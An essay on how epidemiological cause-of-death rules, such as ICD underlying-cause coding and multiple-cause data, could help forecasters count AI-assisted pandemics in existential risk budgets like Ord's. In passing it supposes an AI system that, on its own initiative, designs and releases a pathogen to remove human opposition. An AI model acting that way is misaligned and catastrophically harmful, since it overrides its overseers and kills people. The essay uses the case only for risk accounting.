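# Epidemiological cause-of-death attribution as a model for assigning AI's share of catastrophic risk

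## Why a catastrophe with two causes is hard to count

Cause-of-death attribution is the practice of deciding which disease, injury or other condition to count a death under. It needs rules because people often die of several things at once. Writers on catastrophic risk meet a similar problem when they draw up a risk budget, a table that divides a total probability of catastrophe among named causes, such as artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a pathogen and releases it, and civilisation never recovers from the pandemic. The risk budget has one row for AI and another for engineered pandemics, and it is unclear which row this catastrophe belongs in.

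If a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that causes a catastrophe, a table of catastrophic risk by cause could count the catastrophe under AI or under pathogens. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the group could not have designed the pathogen without the AI system, and the AI system would have killed nobody without the pathogen. Counting the catastrophe in both rows makes them add up to more than the total, but if it appears in only one, readers cannot see that the other cause mattered. A third row for *joint catastrophes*, in which AI and a pathogen both play a causal part, would keep the sum right. However, anyone who asks how much of the total comes from AI would still have to decide how to count that row.

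### Ord's table

The best-known risk budget comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, 2020). He sorts these catastrophes into human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that humanity never recovers from, and a dystopia that it never escapes. He gives his personal estimate of the chance that each cause will bring about such a catastrophe within 100 years. Most of these estimates also appear in a database of published risk estimates that Aird (2020) compiled.

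| Cause of existential catastrophe, 2020 to 2120 | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
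| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

These estimates are Ord's judgements at one date. He asked readers to take them as orders of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low, a margin Aird found surprisingly narrow for the subject. Other people's estimates, collected in Aird's database, differ considerably. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median answers for extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from superintelligent AI and 2 percent from the biggest engineered pandemic. James Fodor's reply to Ord put the AI risk at 0.05 percent, though for one pathway only. Ord's rows sum to about 19 percent and his stated total is about 17, but rounding is enough to explain the difference.

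In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated his earlier figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He declined to give new ones, saying he had rounded them all heavily and none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

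A pathogen that a group designed with AI seems to fit Ord's row for engineered pandemics better than his row for AI. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then a 20 percent chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future, which together give 10 percent. A terrorist helped by a chatbot has no obvious place in that calculation. For engineered pandemics, Ord was thinking about people who set out to make a disease as destructive as possible, whether in a military programme or in a cult that wants to kill everyone.

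But the book also allows the other reading. Aird noticed that Ord never says exactly which AI catastrophes the 1 in 10 estimate covers. Most of Ord's discussion concerns an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and Aird could not tell whether the estimate includes it. If the AI system itself decides to make the pathogen to get rid of human opposition, that seems clearly to be a case of unaligned AI, even though everyone dies of a disease.

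Ord's later remarks put the same danger under two headings. In the 2024 talk he discussed language models that help attackers engineer pathogens under pandemics, treating the models as adding to a spread of biotechnology that was already under way. In *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), a podcast interview from November 2025, he listed bioweapons made on the advice of AI among the four main scenarios for AI risk. Both placements are reasonable, and he wasn't filling in a table either time. But someone who used both remarks to update the 2020 figures would raise both the pandemic and AI rows because of the same danger.

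Joint catastrophes may be too rare for this counting problem to matter. Ord argued roughly this to Wiblin and Koehler about what he called "double catastrophes". If two events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so it is hard for the combination to make up a large part of the total risk. He added that a strong correlation between the two would change the result, and that he was open to someone working out a frightening case.

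I think would be the wrong test for an AI-made pathogen.

[Correction: strike the line above, a drafting slip. The text continues here.]

That argument does not fit an AI-made pathogen well. It concerns two separate disasters that happen to occur in the same century, whereas a joint catastrophe needs only one disaster, in this case a pandemic, that AI helped cause. Capable AI systems can be ordinary and still contribute in this way.

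### Two accounts of the same deaths

Ord has said that people who study existential risk usually sort the risks by their "principal causes", and that he got the idea for another way of sorting them from his earlier work in global health. He credits the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that has estimated since the early 1990s how much health people lose and what causes the loss. Its researchers count the same losses in two ways.

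The first account is a list of diseases and injuries that do not overlap. *Estimating global injuries morbidity and mortality*, a methods paper for the 2017 round of the study, states that every death has one underlying cause, the disease, injury, accident or act of violence that began the chain of events ending in death. It also states that the categories cover every death and that the deaths from all causes add up to all deaths. A risk budget whose rows sum to its total has the same form.

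The second account is a list of risk factors. A risk factor is something that changes the probability of a harm, whether or not it directly causes the harm. For each factor, the researchers ask how much of the loss would have been avoided if people's exposure had been at its least harmful level. The study's paper on causes of death for 2015, *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, contrasts this what-if question with the practice of giving each death a single cause.

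Smoking, for example, appears only in the second account, where it is one of the largest entries. In the first, a smoker who dies of lung cancer is counted under lung cancer.

Entries in the second account can overlap. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) describes a web of factors, some of which act through others. A diet high in sodium, for example, raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure leads to hypertensive heart disease. A death from that disease is counted once in the first account, but it can add to the figures for both sodium and blood pressure in the second. The researchers therefore have to calculate the combined effect of all the factors separately. For 2023, they attributed nearly half of all lost years of healthy life to the 88 factors combined. *Global, regional,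 and national comparative risk assessment* attributes 57.8 percent of deaths in 2015 to the combined effect of the risk factors that the study covered at the time.

Ord applied the second account to existential risk. His main example is war between great powers, which has no row of its own in his table. He told Wiblin and Koehler that ruling out such a war for the next century might remove about a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or more than one percentage point, which is far more than asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute together. He also said that figures of this kind "don't have to add to one". Each figure is for removing one factor while the others remain. Once one factor is gone, removing a second may reduce risk by less than its own figure, because some of the same risk has already gone.

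A single cause can appear in both accounts with different numbers. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe caused directly by climate change at 1 in 1,000. He guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, because the strain it puts on governments and on relations between countries could make other dangers worse. AI could also have two entries, but his 2020 table gives only the risk of catastrophes in which AI is the principal cause, and not how much the total risk would change without AI.

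### Causes that complete one another

Neither account explains what it means for two causes to produce one outcome together. For that, epidemiologists often use the sufficient-component-cause model, which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. In this model, disease occurs when a set of conditions is complete. The complete set is called a sufficient cause, and each condition in it is a component cause. Textbooks usually draw a sufficient cause as a pie whose slices are the components. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component that appears in all of them is a necessary cause.

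Children with the inherited condition phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein, so an ordinary diet damages their brains. Doctors cannot remove the genes, but they can test newborn babies and prescribe a diet low in phenylalanine, which prevents most of the harm. Because the damage needs both the genes and the diet, it would make little sense to ask what percentage of one child's brain damage came from each.

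In the model, no component has special standing because it came first or last, or because a court would blame it. Removing a component breaks the pie it belongs to, but the outcome may still occur if there is a backup cause, meaning something that would have produced the same outcome without the actual cause.

The slices of an AI-made pandemic might include a capable AI system, a laboratory, somebody willing to release the pathogen, a population without immunity, and a vaccine that arrives too late. A risk budget with rows for AI and pandemics lists only two of the slices, presumably because people want to know about them. Nobody can list every slice of a future catastrophe, which is one reason forecasters state probabilities. The same known causes will end in disaster in some futures and not in others, depending on conditions that forecasters cannot see.

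### A thousand imagined futures

The conventions are easier to compare in a small example with 1,000 equally likely futures, 100 of which end in an existential catastrophe. All the numbers are invented. The example includes many joint catastrophes so that different ways of counting them give visibly different results.

| What the catastrophe needs | Who or what starts it | Futures |
|---|---|---|
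| AI and no pathogen | | 35 |
| A pathogen and no AI | Nature or an accidental release | 25 |
| Both AI and a pathogen | AI, on its own initiative | 10 |
| Both AI and a pathogen | People using AI | 30 |
| **All catastrophes** | | **100** |

In the 35 futures, an AI system might take control of infrastructure and weapons without using disease. In the 25, pandemics begin with an animal virus or a laboratory leak, and AI plays no part. The remaining 40 are the joint catastrophes. In 10 of these, an AI system pursuing some goal of its own designs a pathogen and arranges its release without being asked. In the other 30, people decide to make the pathogen and use AI to do it.

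The example makes the simplifying assumptions that nobody deliberately engineers a catastrophic pathogen without AI, although people in the real world might, and that each future contains at most one catastrophe. The word "needs" also has a strict meaning here. Removing either AI or the pathogen would have prevented each of the 40 joint catastrophes, because no other cause would have produced it.

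## Counting each death under one underlying cause

The *single-cause rule* is the convention of counting each death once, under its underlying cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets it out in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the system of codes that countries use to report why people die.

WHO defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", or, when somebody dies from an accident or an attack, the circumstances that produced the injury. WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2010), an instruction manual for the tenth revision (ICD-10), gives prevention as the reason for choosing the first event. Doctors can prevent a death by breaking the chain at any point, but public health workers achieve most by stopping the first cause from operating.

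One of WHO's examples is a patient whose breast cancer spread to the thigh bone. The weakened bone broke, and a clot then blocked an artery in the lungs. If statisticians counted this death under blood clots, their table would give a health ministry little reason to look for breast cancer earlier.

### The death certificate

The doctor, coroner or medical examiner who signs the death certificate makes the first judgement about the cause of death. WHO wants this person to record every condition that led or contributed to the death, so that the coders see all of them.

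Part I of the international form is for the chain of events that led to death. The doctor writes the immediate cause of death on line (a), whatever caused it on line (b), and so on, so the start of the chain is on the lowest line used. In the cancer example, the clot in the lungs is on line (a), the fracture on (b), the tumour in the bone on (c) and the breast cancer on (d). The doctor also estimates how long before death each condition began. Part II is for contributing causes, which are other conditions that helped to bring about the death but were not part of the chain.

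The North Carolina Medical Board gives doctors a completed example in which the chain in Part I runs from diseased coronary arteries to a clot, a heart attack and a ruptured heart muscle. Part II lists diabetes, chronic lung disease and smoking. In the harder case where two conditions seem to have added together, the Board's instructions are to enter the one that most directly caused the death in Part I and the other in Part II. The doctor therefore has to use medical opinion to rank the two causes before a coder applies any rule.

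### From certificate to code

In the United States, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) codes death certificates. Anderson (2023), in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US*, reported that software codes about 85 percent of the records automatically, in less than a day, and that the rest need some human help. NCHS still uses ICD-10 and publishes its current rules in *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026*.

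Coders first use a General Principle and three selection rules to look for the condition that started the chain of events leading to death. They then check six modification rules, A to F, which can replace that condition with one that is more useful for statistics.

| Rule | What the coder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General Principle | Takes the condition that stands alone on the lowest used line, if it could have caused everything above it | Brain haemorrhage, from kidney disease, from cirrhosis: cirrhosis |
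| Rule 1 | Failing that, takes the start of the first chain that leads to the condition listed first | Lung clot, from heart disease, from influenza: heart disease, because influenza cannot cause it |
| Rule 2 | If no chain leads there, takes the condition listed first | "Rheumatic and atherosclerotic heart disease": rheumatic |
| Rule 3 | Switches to another listed condition that obviously caused the one chosen | Clot after bowel surgery for cancer: cancer |
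| Rule A | Ignores a vague condition | Senility gives way to rheumatoid arthritis |
| Rule B | Ignores a trivial condition | Tooth decay gives way to diabetes |
| Rule C | Merges two linked conditions, or prefers one of them | Bronchitis with emphysema: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease |
| Rule D | Prefers the more precise term | Stroke gives way to a clot in the brain |
| Rule E | Prefers the later stage of a disease | Primary syphilis gives way to tertiary syphilis |
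| Rule F | Uses a separate code for late effects | Paralysis a year after polio: late effects of polio |

One of the manual's examples is an ordinary death from heart disease. The doctor has written coronary thrombosis (a clot in a heart artery) on line (a), old degeneration of the heart muscle on line (b), and arteriosclerotic heart disease (hardened and narrowed heart arteries) on line (c). Part II lists high blood pressure and general hardening of the arteries.

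The coder gives every entry a code, including those in Part II, and then looks at line (c). Arteriosclerotic heart disease (I25.1) is the only condition on that line and could have caused both conditions above it, so the coder selects it under the General Principle. Rule 3 does not change this selection, and neither do Rules A and B, since the disease is neither vague nor trivial. Rule C changes it to coronary thrombosis, because the classification links the two conditions and gives the thrombosis priority whenever both appear on a certificate. The death therefore enters the statistics as I21.9, the code for a heart attack.

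In this case the coder initially selects the first link in the chain but ends up recording the last. NCHS explains that the cause chosen in the first stage is not always the most informative one. Hardened arteries are so common and lead to so many different deaths that a table is more useful if it shows what they led to. WHO's guidance also codes a chain that starts with generalised atherosclerosis as a heart attack. The underlying cause in published statistics is the start of the chain unless WHO has decided that a later event is more informative for public health workers.

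The eleventh revision, ICD-11, keeps the definition and the two stages. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) divides the work into eight steps for finding the starting point and four for modifying it. Coders now discard vague and trivial conditions in the first stage. They can also select the first condition on the lowest line when that line lists others, whereas the American version of the General Principle requires a condition that is alone on the line. Most of these changes are procedural, and WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2019) had already introduced the numbered steps for ICD-10.

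### Injuries and attacks

The rule for injuries is the system's closest parallel to a deliberate catastrophe. When the chain starts with an injury, coders select the circumstances that produced it as the underlying cause. In WHO's example, someone loses a leg under a bus and bleeds to death, and the underlying cause is the bus accident, not the bleeding or the lost leg. For a patient who survives a fall downstairs with a head injury, hospitals record the head injury as the main diagnosis, but if the patient dies, the fall becomes the underlying cause.

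The code for the circumstances combines the manner of death, such as accident, suicide or homicide, with the mechanism, such as a firearm or a car crash. Fatal shootings and stabbings by an attacker are both classed as homicides, but an accidental shooting is in a different category, even though the wound may be identical.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NCHS had to decide where terrorism belonged in this scheme. NCHS's *Classification of Death and Injury Resulting from Terrorism* lists homicide as the manner of death and terrorism by a particular means as the mechanism. NCHS gave terrorism with biological weapons the code U01.6 and lists anthrax under it in the accompanying index. Statisticians add these deaths to the homicide total. A death from anthrax is therefore counted as a homicide if the person was infected in a terrorist attack, rather than as a death from infectious disease,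 as it would be if a farmer caught it from a cow.

The attackers' deaths on 11 September show that a death's classification depends on who killed whom. Pennsylvania issued death certificates for everyone who died there that day, including four of the terrorists. NCHS's *Deaths from Terrorism in the United States* records those four deaths as suicides. The rules classify the deaths of the passengers, who died in the same crash, as homicides.

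This is the nearest real precedent for a deliberate pandemic, but it is limited. NCHS attributed only nine American deaths to terrorism from 2002 to 2016, so coders have had little practice with these codes. Anthrax also rarely spreads from person to person, whereas most victims of a pandemic would catch the disease from somebody who meant no harm. The chain of events would still lead back to the release, but a doctor signing a death certificate might have no way of knowing that.

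The federal government, not doctors or coders, decides whether an incident counts as terrorism. Until it designates the incident as terrorism, coders use a general code for assault. The death is a homicide either way, so a delay changes only the more detailed code. Forecasters have no equivalent authority to tell them how to classify a hypothetical catastrophe.

### Why statisticians accept one cause

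The single-cause rule discards a lot of information, but it produces a table whose rows can be added up. If homicides rise by 1,000 and deaths from other causes stay the same, total deaths rise by 1,000. A reader can also combine rows, for example all cancers, without counting any death twice.

A shared rule also makes it possible to compare places and years. Without one, several New York hospitals that treated victims of the attacks before NCHS issued its terrorism codes had to choose codes for themselves. A study by a New York association of health information managers, which NCHS cites, found that the hospitals used at least 15 different codes for the cause of injuries from the same event, so nobody could have counted the victims from their records.

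WHO puts comparability ahead of medical accuracy. It concedes that some of its instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but tells countries not to correct them on their own. It asks them to report apparent errors instead, and it will either explain the rule or change it for everyone. This reasoning is sound for many purposes. A rise in recorded deaths from one disease can reveal a real change even if every country makes the same questionable coding choice, but it may only reflect a new way of coding if each country makes its own improvements.

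Risk budgets could benefit a good deal from a rule like this. When two forecasters give different probabilities for AI, they may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or they may differ only in which category they assign AI-made pathogens to. A shared rule would remove the second possibility, even if it weren't the best rule, as long as everyone knew it and applied it the same way.

### What the rules leave to chance

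NCHS admits in its manual that some of its rules for choosing a cause are "somewhat arbitrary" and can give an unsatisfactory answer. Coders use these rules when the General Principle does not apply to a certificate, often because the doctor has filled in the form badly, and NCHS wants them to ask the doctor first. On a well-completed certificate, the doctor has already identified the start of the chain.

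The fallback rules deal with deaths that have more than one plausible starting point. WHO's ICD-11 guide gives two example certificates that both list pneumonia, a hip fracture, heart failure, a fall over a carpet and diseased coronary arteries. The fall explains the fracture, the diseased arteries explain the heart failure, and either the fracture or the heart failure could have led to the pneumonia. If the doctor writes the fracture and the fall first on their respective lines, the starting point is the fall and the death counts as an accident. Writing the heart failure and the diseased arteries first makes the disease the starting point, and the death counts as natural, although only the order has changed.

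An arbitrary choice of this kind does limited damage in national statistics, because a country records many thousands of deaths and the coders' choices are at least consistent. A risk budget has only a handful of rows, so one decision about joint catastrophes can move a large part of the total from one row to another. The forecaster also has to do the work of both the doctor and the coder, deciding what the chain of events was and then choosing a cause from it.

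### Applying the rule to the imagined futures

Forecasters could borrow the layout of the death certificate for the 40 joint catastrophes among the 1,000 imagined futures.

| Part I | AI acts on its own (10 futures) | People use AI (30 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| (b) | Pandemic | Pandemic |
| (c) | Release of the pathogen | Release of the pathogen |
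| (d) | An AI system sets out to make and release a pathogen | People set out to make a pathogen, with AI's help |

If a forecaster counts each catastrophe by its starting event, the 10 in the first column belong to AI. Adding the 35 that need no pathogen gives AI 45 of the 100 catastrophes. People start the 30 in the second column. A budget with rows only for AI and pandemics has no row for human attackers, so these 30 go to the pandemic row, which rises to 55. The forecaster might record AI's help as another link in the chain or as a contributing cause in Part II, but in neither case would it be the underlying cause.

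If forecasters instead count by the weapon, all 40 joint catastrophes go in the pandemic row because a pathogen does the killing in each. The pandemic row then has 65 catastrophes, and the AI row has only the 35 that need no pathogen. Both methods add up to 100, so readers can't tell from the total which one a forecaster used.

WHO's definition supports the figure of 45. The underlying cause is whatever began the chain of events leading to death, which in an attack is the violence rather than the wound. A deliberately released pathogen has the same role as the bullet in a shooting. The terrorism codes also support this figure, since they classify a death from a biological weapon as homicide and include the weapon only as a detail.

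Someone defending the figure of 35 could reply that WHO sometimes prefers a later link, as it does with the heart attack. Officials who stockpile masks and vaccines need to know how likely a pandemic is, whoever starts it. That need is a good reason to publish the second figure too, but it does not make the pathogen the underlying cause, because WHO asks first about the circumstances for deaths by violence.

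### Who began the chain

The figure of 45 depends on knowing who started each catastrophe. The example stipulates this, but real cases could be much less clear. A group that has wanted to release a pathogen for years and uses AI as it would use a textbook seems to have started the chain of events itself. The start is harder to identify if a chatbot suggests the idea to someone who had never considered it, or if people give an AI agent a vaguely hostile instruction and the agent settles on a pathogen.

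NCHS lists the manners of death as accident, suicide, homicide, undetermined intent, and legal intervention or war. None of these describes a machine that pursues its own goal. A coder who had to classify the 10 futures in which AI acts alone might have to call them accidents, which would hide the feature that worries people most, the AI's pursuit of its own goal.

The chain could also begin earlier, with the company that built the AI system. This makes no difference in the 10 futures, because a developer's mistake and the behaviour of its system both belong in the AI row. But if the chain in the other 30 began when a developer released a system that could design pathogens, all 30 catastrophes would move to the AI row, raising its figure from 45 to 75.

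The North Carolina instructions describe the underlying cause as leading "directly and inevitably" to death, which is one reason not to trace an attack back as far as the release of an AI system. Releasing a system does not inevitably lead to an attack, since most users would never attempt one. But doctors cannot apply this wording strictly. One of the board's examples names diabetes that began 15 years before the death as the underlying cause, and many people live with diabetes for longer than that and die of something else.

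In practice, coders can trace a death only as far back as their codes allow. They can record that someone died in an assault with a firearm, but not who made or sold the gun. Likewise, they can use U01.6 to record that the attackers used a biological weapon, but not how they got it. If forecasters stopped at the same point, the human attacker would be the underlying cause in the 30 futures, and the developer would not appear.

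This rule is clear, but it fits poorly with WHO's purpose. WHO chose the start of the chain because it thought prevention would work best there, but it may be easier to make a few AI companies add safeguards than to find every person who wants to cause a pandemic. Forecasters who follow the definition's wording would count the 30 catastrophes under the attackers, while those who follow its purpose might count them under AI.

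Ord's table leaves the same kind of case unsettled. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe that the estimate of 1 in 10 might cover:

- The AI system is not trying to do what its operators want.
- It is trying to, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It obeys its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power.
- It acts on the values that humanity believes it has, which turn out to be the wrong ones.
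- It has no aims of its own but makes the world less stable, for instance by upsetting nuclear strategy.

The 30 futures in which people use AI to make a pathogen belong to the third kind, usually called misuse. Aird saw three ways to read Ord's estimate. It might cover all five kinds, leave out some that Ord considers negligible, or leave out some that are serious. In the last case, the table gives no direct estimate for the omitted kinds. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds could contribute substantially to the risk, so the last reading would be the most worrying, because the full risk from AI would then be higher than 1 in 10.

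If the 1 in 10 includes misuse, a terrorist's AI-made pathogen could be counted in both that figure and the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If it excludes misuse, the pathogen may be counted only in the pandemic figure, or in neither if Ord was not considering AI-assisted attacks when he estimated pandemic risk.

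## Recording every contributing cause

Forecasters have to choose between counting an AI-made pandemic under AI and counting it under pathogens only if each catastrophe can have just one cause. They could instead report how many catastrophes involve AI, how many involve a pathogen and how many involve both. Statistical offices already do something like this with deaths. They publish each death under its underlying cause but also keep the codes for every other condition on the certificate, so researchers can count the deaths in which a disease played any part.

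### One death under several headings

Statisticians call these fuller records multiple-cause-of-death data. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) gives the example of a smoker with lung cancer, high blood pressure and diabetes, whose cancer spreads until several organs fail. In the usual statistics, this is one death from lung cancer. In the multiple-cause data, the same death also appears under diabetes and high blood pressure.

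The counts under all the headings therefore add up to more than the number of deaths, so a total has to come from counting each death once. Bishop, Sheehan and Gourley, in *What Do Australians Die from?*, counted 605,878 causes on the certificates of the 183,131 people whose deaths Australia registered in 2023, or about 3.3 causes each.

Researchers can also count deaths by combination of causes. *Demographic and regional trends in pneumonia and sepsis related mortality*, an American study of adults who died between 1999 and 2020, includes a death only if the certificate lists both pneumonia and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The study counts these deaths regardless of which of the two the coders selected as the underlying cause.

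To see whether two conditions occur together more often than chance would explain, Gorina and Lentzner, in *Multiple Causes of Death in Old Age*, compare the actual number of deaths that involve both with an expected number:

expected deaths with A and B = (deaths with A × deaths with B) ÷ all deaths

In 2004, 399,666 Americans aged 65 to 74 died. Stroke was listed on 35,937 of their death certificates and diabetes on 50,507, so about 4,542 would have listed both if the two were unrelated. In fact, 6,813 did, which is 1.5 times as many. A ratio of actual to expected deaths well above 1 is a sign of the kind of correlation that Ord said would change his result for double catastrophes.

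This ratio could mislead forecasters. AI plays a part in 75 of the 100 imagined catastrophes and a pathogen in 65, so the formula gives an expected overlap of about 49. The actual overlap is 40, which makes it look as if AI and pathogens tend to occur apart, even though AI helped to make 40 of the 65 pathogens. The ratio is low because every catastrophe in the example needs at least one of the two causes, so those without a pathogen always involve AI. Across all 1,000 futures, the expected overlap is only about 5, and the actual overlap is eight times that.

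Death certificates have a similar limitation, because they cover only people who died. Gorina and Lentzner found cancer listed with other major chronic illnesses less often than expected. This may partly be because cancer can kill people who have no other serious disease.

### What a single code leaves out

In Gorina and Lentzner's figures for the 1,755,669 Americans aged 65 and over who died in 2004, the difference between how often doctors mentioned a condition and how often coders selected it as the underlying cause varies widely across conditions.

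| Condition | Deaths with it as underlying cause | Deaths with any mention of it | Mentions per selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 385,847 | 435,162 | 1.1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 65,313 | 100,247 | 1.5 |
| Heart disease | 533,302 | 903,595 | 1.7 |
| Diabetes | 53,956 | 174,130 | 3.2 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 52,760 | 175,361 | 3.3 |

Diabetes looks about a seventh as important as cancer in the first column and two-fifths as important in the second. Neither column measures how many deaths diabetes caused, but the second shows that doctors thought it worth recording in one death out of ten, whereas the usual statistics attribute only 3 percent of deaths to it.

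More recent data from Australia show the same pattern. According to AIHW's *What most commonly causes death in Australia?*, dementia was involved in 18 percent of deaths in 2022 and was the underlying cause of 9 percent. Diabetes was involved in about four times as many deaths as were attributed to it as the underlying cause. Sepsis was a direct consequence of the underlying cause in 6.2 percent of deaths, yet it was not among the leading underlying causes, because it usually follows from another illness or injury and coders trace the death back to that. A hospital manager would learn very little from a table of underlying causes about whether preventing sepsis would be worthwhile.

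*Shifting competing underlying causes of death among U.S. decedents with diabetes* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts U.S. deaths in which diabetes was on the certificate but coders selected another underlying cause. These deaths numbered 246,426 in 2024, or about 8 percent of all deaths, compared with 141,371 in 1999. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels were the underlying cause in nearly half of them over the whole period. COVID-19 was the underlying cause in about a fifth in both 2020 and 2021, and in 1.3 percent in 2024. Underlying causes alone would not have shown how many people with diabetes died of COVID-19, because those deaths are all counted under COVID-19.

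The closest parallel to an AI-made pathogen comes from *Underlying and contributing causes of mortality from CDC WONDER* (2025), in which Minhas, Sperling and colleagues examined 233,940 American death certificates from 2011 to 2019 that listed both diabetes and a heart attack. The recorded underlying cause was the heart attack in 54 percent of these cases, diabetes in 35 percent, and something else in the rest. Some of this variation must be real, since diabetes leads to some heart attacks and not to others. But Minhas and colleagues think it also reflects differences in how doctors fill in the form. A count of certificates that list both conditions is the same whichever one the coders select as the underlying cause.

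In *Multi-morbidity and frailty at death*, Frova, Grippo and colleagues tried to find out how often a death has only one cause. They studied people who died in Italy in 2014 at the age of 50 or over. They could not simply count the entries on each death certificate, because several entries may describe one disease and its consequences. Their program removes vague entries and signs of frailty from the main chain, then uses tables from coding software to remove any condition that another entry could explain. They class the death as multi-morbid if more than one unrelated condition remains, or if the doctor listed contributing causes separately.

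By this test, more than 60 percent of deaths between the ages of 80 and 89 were multi-morbid, as were over 40 percent even among the youngest people in the study. One certificate, for somebody in their early nineties, gives a disease of the brain's blood vessels as the underlying cause and also lists diabetes, kidney disease, a degenerating heart muscle, Parkinson's disease, an underactive thyroid and obesity. On another certificate, the selected cause does not match anything the doctor wrote, because the rules merge two diseased heart valves into a single code.

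The Italian method also shows that a list of mentions can mix separate causes with consequences of the same cause. When a womb tumour spreads to the lung, the list gains a second entry for the same disease. Likewise, in 10 of the joint catastrophes, the pathogen is a consequence of the AI system's own actions. In the 30 that people start, the AI system is more like a separate condition that made things worse. A forecaster who records only that AI and a pathogen were both involved cannot tell these cases apart.

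### Dying of COVID-19 or with it

The COVID-19 pandemic turned this technical question into a public argument. Many of those who died were old and already ill, and critics of the official figures said these people had died with the virus, not of it.

In April 2020 WHO told doctors to certify a death as due to COVID-19 if a person with a confirmed or probable infection had died of an illness consistent with COVID-19, unless there was another clear cause, unrelated to the disease, such as an injury. Doctors were still supposed to list pre-existing conditions that had contributed. But WHO did not want coders to count the death under cancer or heart disease just because that condition had made the infection more dangerous.

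People can still misread records that list every contributing cause. In August 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that COVID-19 was the only cause on about 6 percent of the death certificates that mentioned it. The other entries included pneumonia and respiratory failure, which COVID-19 often causes, and conditions that people had lived with for years. Many people on social media wrongly concluded that the virus had killed only 6 percent of those counted, but COVID-19 can be necessary to a death that also has other causes.

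England's daily figures had a different problem. Public Health England, the national health agency, counted everyone who had ever tested positive and later died, without using death certificates. Someone who recovered in April and died in a car crash in July therefore counted as a COVID-19 death. In August 2020 the government limited the main count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and the total for the United Kingdom fell by more than 5,000, from about 46,700, although no death certificates had changed.

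The Australian Bureau of Statistics report *COVID-19 Mortality in Australia* (2023) lists 19,510 deaths from or with COVID-19 up to the end of July 2023. COVID-19 was the underlying cause of 15,460 of these, or 79 percent. The other 4,050 people died of something else, such as cancer, and COVID-19 contributed. Because the report separates the two groups, a reader who thinks that only the first should count can use the figure of 15,460, and the statisticians can publish without settling that question. "With" has a stricter meaning here than it had in England's early figures. A doctor or coroner had to judge that the infection contributed, so a positive test before a fatal car crash would not be enough.

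Using one rule for all infections would mislead. According to ABS's *Deaths due to COVID-19, influenza and RSV in Australia*, COVID-19 and influenza are usually the underlying cause when they play a part in a death, while respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which infects the lungs and airways, is more often a contributor. ABS therefore advises people who want to follow the effects of RSV to look at both counts.

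Some overlaps only reflect missing information. The 2021 round of the Global Burden of Disease study had a category called "other pandemic-related outcomes". *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports that the 2023 round dropped it because better data allowed researchers to assign those outcomes to specific causes. Better data might also correct which catastrophes belong in a row for joint causes, but no amount of data would reduce a pandemic that needed both AI and a pathogen to just one of them.

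### A row for both

In the imagined futures, a budget that records the overlap has three rows.

| What the catastrophe involves | Catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI only | 35 |
| A pathogen only | 25 |
| Both AI and a pathogen | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** |

The rows sum to 100 without anyone deciding whether the 40 joint catastrophes are "really" about AI, and readers can still add those 40 to whichever row they like. AI plays a part in 75 catastrophes and a pathogen in 65, which sum to 140 because both figures include the same 40. Readers who count by the weapon can recover the earlier figures of 35 for AI and 65 for pandemics. Those who count by who started the catastrophe also need to know that AI acted on its own in 10 of the 40, so that split is worth printing too.

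Ord's table does not allow this. Suppose his 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics each included every catastrophe in which that cause played a part. The overlap could then be between zero and 1 in 30, and the chance of a catastrophe involving either cause could be between 10 and about 13 percent. If the table also gave the size of the overlap, readers could calculate the total.

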